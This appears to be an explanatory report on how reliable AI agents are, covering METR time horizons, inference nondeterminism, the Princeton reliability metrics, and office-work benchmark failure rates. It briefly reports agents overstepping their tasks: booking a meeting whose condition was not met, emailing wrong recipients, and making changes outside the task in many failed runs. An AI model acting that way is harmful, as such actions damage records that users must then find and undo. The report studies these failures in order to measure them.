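For the 80% horizon, p = 0.8, so 1/p − 1 is 1/4. When β is small, the curve is shallow and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon.

A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The Thinkingbox results showed the same concentration of failures.

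### The latest figures

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) report that public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025.

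METR's March 2026 analysis put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Both figures come from METR's previous set of about 230 tasks, with typically eight attempts at each, so the 12-hour and 27-hour figures do not belong to the same trend.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a wide 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous task set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable, which is one reason it needed harder tasks.

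The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR revised its task set in early 2026. Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over seven when the roughly 15% of tasks that were public were excluded, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of them. METR found no sign that the model had memorised those tasks, and suspects the drop shows how much a small number of tasks can affect the estimate.

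Human timings add further error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in those timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. METR's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of how long a task a particular agent can complete.

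### From 50% to 80% and 99%

Few companies would let an agent act unchecked if it failed half the time. To use its 50% horizon to estimate the task length it can handle at a higher success rate, they need to know how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple shape in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord assumed a constant hazard, meaning that every minute of human working time adds the same risk of failure. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Success then halves over each additional stretch of length h, much as a radioactive substance decays:

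P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for t gives a p-horizon of h × ln(1/p) / ln 2, where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord found that this model fitted METR's early data reasonably well, but presented it as a hypothesis because the data came from one set of tasks.

Later estimates suggest a shallower curve. If the hazard were constant, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, tdo (2025) quotes METR's original horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes (50%) and 25 minutes (80%), a ratio of 5.5. For Opus 4.6, the ratio is about 10. These pairs correspond to β of about 0.81 and 0.59 in METR's logistic formula.

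Applying each curve to a 27-hour horizon gives very different results:

| Curve | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 27 hours | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.81 | 27 hours | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.59 | 27 hours | 2.6 hours | 40 seconds |

The table shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of curve. It does not forecast what a current model can do, because the two values of β come from older models and tasks. All three curves give the same estimate at 50% success, but their estimates differ by a factor of about three at 80% and about 35 at 99%.

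The curve's shape also affects how long a company might have to wait for 99% reliability. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon under a constant hazard reaches any given task length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does. With β at 0.59, the delay is about 40 months.

The figure of 0.59 may be too low. METR found that occasional failures on very easy tasks strongly affect the logistic fit. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures make the whole curve shallower. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Errors in the human timings also flatten the curve. After roughly correcting for them, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50%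 horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of six.

METR also tried a Weibull curve, which allows the risk per minute to change with length:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k = 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, and when k is below 1, that risk falls as tasks get longer. The published estimates for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.5, or about 0.66 after correcting for timing errors. In METR's tests on held-out tasks, this curve predicted results about as well as the logistic one. The evidence therefore favours a risk per minute that falls with task length, as a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce.

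*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a more complicated relationship between how long a task takes a human and how difficult it is for an AI. It estimated this relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming its shape in advance. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. An agent that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to being able to do 30-minute ones, but needs a much larger improvement to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Two of the three 99% estimates in the table, 23 minutes and six minutes, fall between two and 30 minutes, where a tiny change in the success rate can move the estimated horizon by many minutes, so the difference between them means little.

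Nobody has tested either the constant-hazard or the logistic estimate at 99%. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 300 different tasks of similar length, all completed successfully. METR's previous set had only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. METR gives this shortage as one reason for not publishing a 99% horizon. It also says the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time, and that faulty tasks would greatly affect the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon.

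Real agents may also fail at a small rate regardless of task length. In one of METR's alternative curves, an agent fails 0.5% of the time even on the easiest task. If the slope stays at 0.59, this cuts the 40 seconds in the table to less than 15. If the minimum failure rate were above 1%, no task would be short enough for 99% reliability. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but that prediction covers only growth, not the current length of the 99% horizon.

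### What a horizon does not measure

METR measured its horizons on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. In follow-up research, it found that horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed in length. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by reading the screen. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A 27-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would process insurance claims through an old desktop program.

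The task times come from professionals with no previous knowledge of the project, so METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. An experienced employee might finish it much faster. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Data from inside AI companies suggests that this gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because the comparison converts scores from a different capability index into METR-style horizons. Staff may also give agents some tasks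 that nobody could complete, which would shorten the measured horizon. Still, even if the conversion were off by a factor of several, a substantial difference would remain.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person would need to do it, so it also isn't the length of time a company can leave an agent alone. METR says that when agents succeed, they usually work several times faster than a person. An agent with a 27-hour horizon might spend only an afternoon on a task that would take a person 27 hours, and it might still fail.

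A day of routine requests counts as many short tasks rather than one long one. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Similarly, if an employee takes five minutes to process a refund, 200 refunds would take almost 17 hours of human work, but the agent faces 200 short tasks. An agent with a 99% chance of handling each refund correctly will make two mistakes on average. If the errors are independent, it has only a 13% chance of getting all 200 right. For a company that handles many short requests, the success rate on a single request is more useful than the time horizon.

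## Does a pipeline give the same result twice?

A success rate is an average over many runs, so it doesn't show whether a particular customer would get the same refund if the workflow handled their message again. Even in the refund pipeline, the two steps that call a model can produce different outputs from the same message. Some of this variation comes from deliberate randomness in how models generate text, and some from how servers do arithmetic.

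### Random sampling

The probabilities from which a model samples each token come from scores, one for every token it could choose. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the model reads the vague message about the kettle that dribbles a bit, and gives "faulty" a score of 1.2 and "unwanted" a score of 1.0. If no other token has a realistic chance, the model picks "faulty" 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.1. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

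A temperature of zero should make the label repeatable, but the label can still be wrong. An error that occurs in only some runs at a higher temperature should then occur in every run or in none. If the customer has only changed their mind, the shop overpays in 55% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in every run at zero. If the kettle really is faulty, a temperature of zero removes the error.

Users can't always choose the temperature. Rabanser and colleagues had to leave reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, at their default settings because the providers don't let users change the temperature.

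### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a short program adds the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and gets 102 different totals. A model computes its token scores from a great many such sums, so when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one ranks first.

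The order in which a graphics chip adds numbers changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. In a large batch, each of the chip's processors can add up the numbers for one request by itself. In a small batch, some processors would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum between several of them and combines the parts at the end, which changes the rounding. Differences between runs are commonly attributed to processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found this explanation mostly wrong. When it multiplied the same large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

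The batch size depends on how busy the server is. A customer's message might therefore get one label at a quiet hour and another at a busy one, even if the message and the shop's settings are the same. The server is still deterministic, because the same set of requests would always give the same results, but a single user can't control the other requests.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post on the work, reports 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and the model then computes the rest of the answer from a different text. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, to add in the same order whatever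 the batch size, and all the answers were then the same.

### What repeatable output costs

Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines can now turn on a similar fix. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents an optional mode in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for SGLang, a rival program, that also works at temperatures above zero. Sampling at those temperatures is random, but it can be repeated because the "random" draws come from a formula that gives the same sequence from the same starting state.

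These modes don't yet remove every source of variation. *Vosti* (2026) calls a system deterministic if it computes scores identical to the last bit whenever the model, deployment configuration, prompt and sampler state are the same. In its tests, the scores differed under both the vLLM and SGLang modes when the server varied things such as the batch size, how it divided up a long prompt, or whether it reused earlier work on the same opening text. Splitting a model across a different number of chips can also change the results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this with another set of kernels.

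Estimates of how much repeatable output slows processing vary widely. In Thinking Machines' test, a job that took 26 seconds with vLLM's standard kernels took 42 seconds, about 60% longer, with the repeatable ones, according to a discussion of the work on OpenAI's developer forum. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of 11 needed repeatable output, the server's total output fell by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a delay of only about 1.8% with kernels tuned for one family of chips. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast standard kernels but pads the work so that they always run in the same shape, which gave 15% to 324% more output than kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. The tests used different models, chips and baselines, so the figures can't be ranked, but they suggest that the slowdown is shrinking.

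A company that rents access to a model from a provider can't switch on these modes itself. In 2025, Thinking Machines described nearly all such services as nondeterministic. *LLM-42* found in January 2026 that engineers used repeatable inference mostly for debugging and verification, and suggested that this was because of its overhead.

Repeatable inference would let an operator replay a failed run exactly and see where it went wrong, but it wouldn't ensure that two customers with the same complaint get equal treatment, because they would almost never use the same words.

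### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues measured several kinds of variation at once, in the most thorough study of the subject so far. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, and divided them into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
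| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
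| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 GAIA questions and the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where possible. GPT-4o reworded each instruction five ways. To test robustness, they made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed details such as field names and time formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent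 had broken any rules.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score). Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

### A corrected formula

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, contained a mistake in its outcome consistency score, and four readers independently pointed it out. The score was meant to range from 0, when half the runs of a task succeed and half fail, to 1, when all runs end the same way.

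If a share p of K runs succeeds, the spread of the results is p(1 − p). The original formula used a version of the spread meant for estimating a wider population, which is larger by a factor of K/(K − 1), and divided it by p(1 − p). For any task with mixed results, the answer was therefore always K/(K − 1), or 1.25 with five runs. Subtracting this from 1 gave −0.25, which the software raised to 0. The corrected formula divides the observed spread by 0.25, the largest value it can take:

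consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

| Successes in 5 runs | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The original score rated an agent that failed once in five runs as no more consistent than one that failed twice. The correction can only raise scores, so higher figures in the final version are not evidence of progress on their own. On Princeton's tracker, which uses the corrected figures and reflects the repairs to GAIA's leaked answers, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87.

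### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy varies far more between agents than reliability does. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models are clearly more accurate but only slightly more reliable by this measure. Reliability has improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors.

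This finding is easy to misread because outcome consistency can stay flat, or even fall, while an agent succeeds more often. An agent that succeeds in one run out of five on every task scores 0.36. If it improves to four out of five, its failure rate falls from 80% to 20%, but its score is still 0.36. If an agent goes from never succeeding to succeeding in three runs out of five on every task, its score falls from 1 to 0.04. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14, presumably because it fails the same tasks every time.

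The robustness scores have the same property because they are ratios. If rewording the tasks cuts one agent's accuracy from 40% to 36% and another's from 90% to 81%, both score 0.9, although the first fails 64% of the reworded tasks and the second 19%. The Brier score depends more on accuracy. An agent that always gives its true average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.84 if it is 80%, so better accuracy can raise the overall score a little even if the agent can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

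The normalisation is deliberate. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, that accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability concerns their nature. Two agents with equal accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are, which is a good reason to measure consistency. The study found that the remaining failures haven't become much easier to anticipate, but a flat score isn't evidence that agents fail as often as before.

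Rabanser and colleagues accept that the issue wouldn't matter if accuracy were high enough. For unattended work with high stakes, they put the threshold at 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the higher figure would take 300,000 runs without a failure. They also note that the reliability trend in their February data would reach 100% in about three years if it continued in a straight line. They don't expect this because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the one before, but that is a prediction and not a result of the study.

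The consistency scores may also be somewhat unfair to newer models. Older models ran at temperature zero, while reasoning models ran at their default settings, so random sampling could add to their variation. On GAIA, web pages can also change between runs. The study used only one harness per benchmark, and another harness might give different results.

### Rewording does more harm than broken tools

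Agents coped well when tools timed out or returned errors. On the tracker, they average 0.97 for handling these faults, and eight of the 15 agents have a perfect score. They average 0.86 for handling reworded instructions, and every agent scores lower on rewording than on faults. This is a problem for a company that has tested its workflow only on neatly worded requests, because customers often phrase the same request differently.

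How well models handle rewording seems to depend on the task. Most of the leading models did well on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense, but several did much worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to an entirely different web search. Some of the loss may be due to the rewordings themselves, since GPT-4o could have dropped or changed a detail when it wrote them. The fault test was also fairly mild. For example, it didn't include a tool whose data had been reorganised or replaced by a new version.

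*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini succeeded in 96.9% of 160 runs with the original instructions. It succeeded in 88.1% of another 160 runs with reworded instructions, some of which also contained irrelevant details or a correction partway through. With both rewording and faults, success fell to 84%.

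Gupta's results on faults alone are less clear. In the main experiment, faults reduced success by 7.5% with one harness and 10% with another, but in a separate test agents succeeded in 96.3% of runs despite a mixture of faults. Gupta identifies rate limits, where a service refuses calls that come too quickly, as the most damaging fault, but each type was tested in 80 runs, and the gap between rate limits and the mixture was only two runs. Gupta also advises expecting 70% to 80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. This goes further than the results, in which even the combined conditions lowered success by about 13 percentage points.

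### Confidence that fits the average but not the case

An operator could tolerate inconsistent results if the agent passed its doubtful cases to an employee. That requires high discrimination, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models, but discrimination hasn't improved consistently. Discrimination rose on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75 across the 15 agents. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, scores 0.80 for calibration and 0.54 for discrimination.

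An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated but useless for telling which cases it is likely to get wrong. If an agent handles 80% of a shop's refunds correctly and reports 80% confidence every time, its ratings are right on average, but the shop can't use them to decide which refunds an employee should check.

### Where repeated runs diverge

The Princeton study found that agents tend to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. The tracker's consistency scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

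*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined individual tool calls. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each performed 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, for 1,140 runs in total. One task was to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

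Between runs, the sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the inputs to those tools averaged only 0.69. The final messages almost never matched word for word. When two runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps 60% of the time. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", made the inputs vary more, and the wording of the task mattered more than the choice of model.

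Model and task combinations with more consistent tool sequences had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Variation in the inputs to those tools had no clear link with success. Yagubyan concludes that operators can use the sequence of tools as a sign of reliability and treat variation in the inputs as harmless. The first conclusion is weakened by the grading, which failed any run that left out a required tool, because leaving out a tool also makes the sequence less consistent. The second wouldn't hold for refunds. If one run refunds $60 and another refunds $51 through the same payment tool, their tool sequences are identical and the whole error is in the input.

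Newer models also vary on tasks with a strict procedure. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 simulated emergencies, such as an engine failure or an electrical fire, in two types of light aircraft. The model monitored the instruments and set the switches while another pilot flew. A run succeeded only if every control ended in the right position and the model broke no safety rule. The models had no access to the emergency checklists, so they had to rely on their own knowledge.

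Each model attempted every task three times. In 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (30.6%), the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The true share of unpredictable pairs is probably higher, because a model with a 90% chance of success on a task would get the same result three times in a row 73% of the time.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran each of the 73 tasks three times. It succeeded in 72.6% of the 219 runs and completed 53.4% of the tasks in all three runs. These figures imply mixed results on at least 21 tasks (29%), so it was not clearly more repeatable than the other models. Weaker models fail many tasks every time, which lowers their share of mixed results. Models with similar success rates can also differ in how consistently they complete the same tasks. Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash both succeeded in about 59% of runs, but Qwen completed 50.7% of tasks in all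 three runs and Gemini completed 42.5%.

Many runs failed because the model left out steps it was evidently able to perform. Depending on the model, 44% to 89% of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in at least one of the model's other two runs of the same task. Two-thirds of all failed runs achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but left something else undone.

Other errors recurred because models repeated the same faulty reasoning. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the standby battery off while restoring power because the fire procedure had included switching it off, although the aircraft's manual requires it to be on. Yuan and colleagues found four types of emergency in which at least three of the four models they examined gave the same plausible but wrong reason for departing from the manual. On the 20 tasks of these types, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of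 runs, against 80% on 20 comparison tasks. Running a task again might recover a forgotten step, but it is unlikely to correct faulty reasoning that the model repeats in every run.

### When the provider changes the model

Even perfectly repeatable inference gives the same results only while the model and the machines stay the same. Thinking Machines notes that a different chip or software version can change the results. A provider can replace either without telling its customers, and can also update the model without changing its name. The new version might label a dribbling kettle "unwanted" where the old one chose "faulty", even if the shop hadn't changed its code or instructions.

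A new version of a pipeline can do better on average and still get wrong some cases that the old version got right. Suppose the old version handles 950 of 1,000 test messages correctly and the new one handles 970. The new version might have fixed 40 errors and introduced 20 others, in cases the shop had stopped worrying about.

For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests at regular intervals, though their study compares different models and doesn't follow one service over time. Small changes take many runs to detect. If the success rate falls from 99% to 98%, errors double, but an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2,300 independent runs before it and as many after.

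A team that hosts an open-weight model avoids surprise updates, because the model changes only when the team replaces it. If the team rents a model instead, it may be able to request a fixed version and use it until the provider withdraws it. Repeatable inference would also make changes easier to detect. The team could save a few hundred prompts with their outputs and rerun them every night, and a single different token would show that something had changed. With ordinary inference, the same difference might only mean that the server was busy.

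## How often do current agents fail at office work?

On the main tests of office work published in 2026, the best agents failed in 2% to 84% of runs. Four of these tests appeared earlier: WorkBench, Thinkingbox, BizAgentBench and Bechard and colleagues' comparison of agents on business software. Part of that comparison uses ServiceNow, a platform where companies handle IT support requests.

Two other tests use larger professional projects. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance commissions, such as floor plans and animated advertisements. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the index's latest results. APEX-Agents consists of assignments for investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. It comes from Mercor, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers.

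| Study | Tasks | Model | Runs per task | Failed runs | Every run succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles and Miller, June 2026 | 690 short office tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 2.3% | – |
| Mercor, October 2026 | 240 professional assignments | Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 17.6% | – |
| Bechard and colleagues, early 2026 models | 330 ServiceNow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 21.3% | 40.6% of task types |
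| Li and colleagues, late 2026 | 507 customer and staff requests | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 33.5% | 47.5% of tasks |
| Li and colleagues, late 2026 | The same 507 requests | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 41.7% | 45.6% of tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues, late 2026 | 50 long payment tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 36.0% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, late 2026 | The same 50 tasks | GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 38.7% | 40.0% of tasks |
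| Center for AI Safety, July 2026 | 240 freelance projects | Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 84.2% | – |

### Short tasks with complete instructions

Agents fail least often on WorkBench, where each task is a single written instruction and there is no customer to question. The agent can use 26 tools and take at most 20 steps. In March 2024, the best agent, GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 96.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 95.5% and GPT-5.5 94.9%. Corrections to the benchmark account for a small part of the rise.

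Styles and Miller report that GPT-4 did harm on 26% of tasks, for instance by emailing the wrong recipient, while Fable 5 did so on only 1.9%. But Fable 5 failed on 2.3% of tasks in total, including the harmful cases, so most of its failures were harmful (about 13 of 16), compared with fewer than half of GPT-4's. This contradicts their conclusion that the strongest agents now fail "almost entirely in harmless ways".

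Agents do harm much less often because they fail less often, but each remaining failure is more likely to do damage. One reason may be that the 2024 harness had to extract tool calls from free text. GPT-4 often got the format wrong, so those calls never ran and changed nothing. Current agents rarely make that mistake, so when they fail, they have usually taken some action. In one task, the user asked the agent to check whether Dmitri had overdue tasks and, if so, to book a meeting. Dmitri had two tasks due that day, which weren't yet overdue, but the agent booked the meeting anyway.

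Cheaper and older models do much worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash costs about a fifth as much per task as Fable 5 but failed more than three times as often, 8.0% of the time. GPT-5.1 failed on 40.0% of tasks and did harm on 18.1%. Mistral Small 4 completed 38.3% of tasks and did harm on 44.3%.

### Requests from customers and staff

On Thinkingbox, the agent has to question a simulated customer or employee, apply a company policy and change the right records. Each model did 10,140 runs, 20 per task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of them and GPT-5.4 in 65.4%, a gap too small to rank one above the other. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3%, and Kimi-K3, the best open-weight model, in 57.4%.

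Success also varied between the five businesses in the test:

| Business | Actions per task | Words in policy | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 4.4 | 945 | 80.7% | 76.3% | 71.7% | 82.2% |
| Car insurer | 4.7 | 2,471 | 65.8% | 62.7% | 46.6% | 50.8% |
| Consulting firm (IT and HR) | 5.8 | 1,747 | 66.2% | 54.6% | 56.8% | 51.6% |
| Online bank (IT support) | 6.7 | 3,392 | 70.6% | 65.3% | 60.9% | 41.4% |
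| Hotel bookings | 8.8 | 3,684 | 50.0% | 68.1% | 55.9% | 61.8% |

All four models did best on the shop, but the order of the other tasks differed between models. Opus 5 did worst on hotel bookings, which were GPT-5.4's second-best task. Older models' results can vary even more from task to task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of runs at the shop and 8.3% at the insurer, so a company that had tested it only on retail refunds would not have known how badly it handled insurance claims.

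Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs into four groups. In 96.4% of Opus 5's failures, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. In one run, Daniel, a newly promoted employee, asked for permission to edit records in a system he could already read. Under the policy, the agent had to treat an upgrade as a new access request, but it tried to grant the access directly. The attempt failed because Daniel already had an account.

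In 2.0% of its failures, Opus 5 made the wrong change without a tool error. It never made a required change in 0.8%, and left the conversation with the user incomplete in another 0.8%. Across 14 models, tool errors accounted for an average of 79.9% of failures, wrong changes for 10.3%, missing changes for 2.9% and incomplete conversations for 7.0%.

These shares are a poor measure of the damage. Li and colleagues assigned each run to the first group that fitted, starting with tool errors, so a run with both a tool error and a wrong change counts only as a tool error. A separate analysis of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models compared the final records with the correct ones. In 43% of these runs, the agent had made a change that wasn't part of the task. Somebody would have to find and undo that change as well as do the original job.

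### What 20 runs of the same task reveal

Opus 5 completed 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs and failed 106 in all 20. If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would complete only about 0.03% of tasks in all 20 runs (0.665^20), so it would probably not do so on any of the 507. The probability of failing a given task 20 times in a row would be less than one in a billion.

Opus 5 had mixed results on the other 160 tasks, succeeding in about 60% of runs. The 106 tasks it never completed make up 21% of the benchmark but account for 62% of its failed runs. If a company could identify those tasks and give them to employees, the agent's failure rate would fall from 33.5% on all tasks to 15.9% on the rest.

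The same calculation gives very different results for other models:

| Model | Failed runs, all tasks | Tasks never completed | Failed runs without those tasks | Tasks always completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 106 | 15.9% | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 45 | 28.3% | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 147 | 17.9% | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 42.6% | 31 | 38.9% | 68 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 fail about equally often, but Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt at almost twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra has a worse average than GPT-5.4 but would still be a better choice for a company that can choose which tasks to automate. Kimi-K3 completed more of the tasks at least once than any other model, but it completed few of them reliably. The average success rate alone would therefore rank these models in the wrong order for such a company.

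GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 20 runs on 231 of 507 tasks, or 45.6%. Li and colleagues report a slightly higher pass^20 of 46.9% because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives partial credit to a task with 19 successes.

At least 75 of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never completed are possible, because Kimi-K3 completed all but 31 of the full 507 at least once. Earlier benchmarks contained many impossible tasks, but here most of Opus 5's consistent failures reflect weaknesses in the model rather than faults in the test. A company that changes models would therefore have to choose again which tasks to give the new one.

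An agent can complete a task in all 20 test runs and still fail it later. Twenty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on that task, and an agent with a true success rate of 95% has a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Opus 5 would probably fail some of the 241 tasks eventually.

A company also has to recognise from each new customer request whether it belongs to a type the agent handles well. This is harder than repeating known tasks because the request won't be identical to any of the test cases.

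### Choosing by type of task

Bechard and colleagues tested whether an agent that can do one version of a routine job can do the others. Their ServiceNow tasks cover 33 types of job, such as creating a support ticket or ordering equipment from a catalogue. Each type has ten versions with different records and values. The best agents overall worked through a terminal, sending commands directly to the platform instead of clicking through its web pages.

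With Claude Opus 4.6, the terminal agent succeeded on 78.7% of tasks but completed all ten versions for only 40.6% of task types. A company that automated a job because the agent had handled one ticket correctly would often see it fail on a later ticket. The failures were concentrated in certain task types. If every task had been equally hard, the agent would have completed all ten versions for only about 9% of types (0.787^10).

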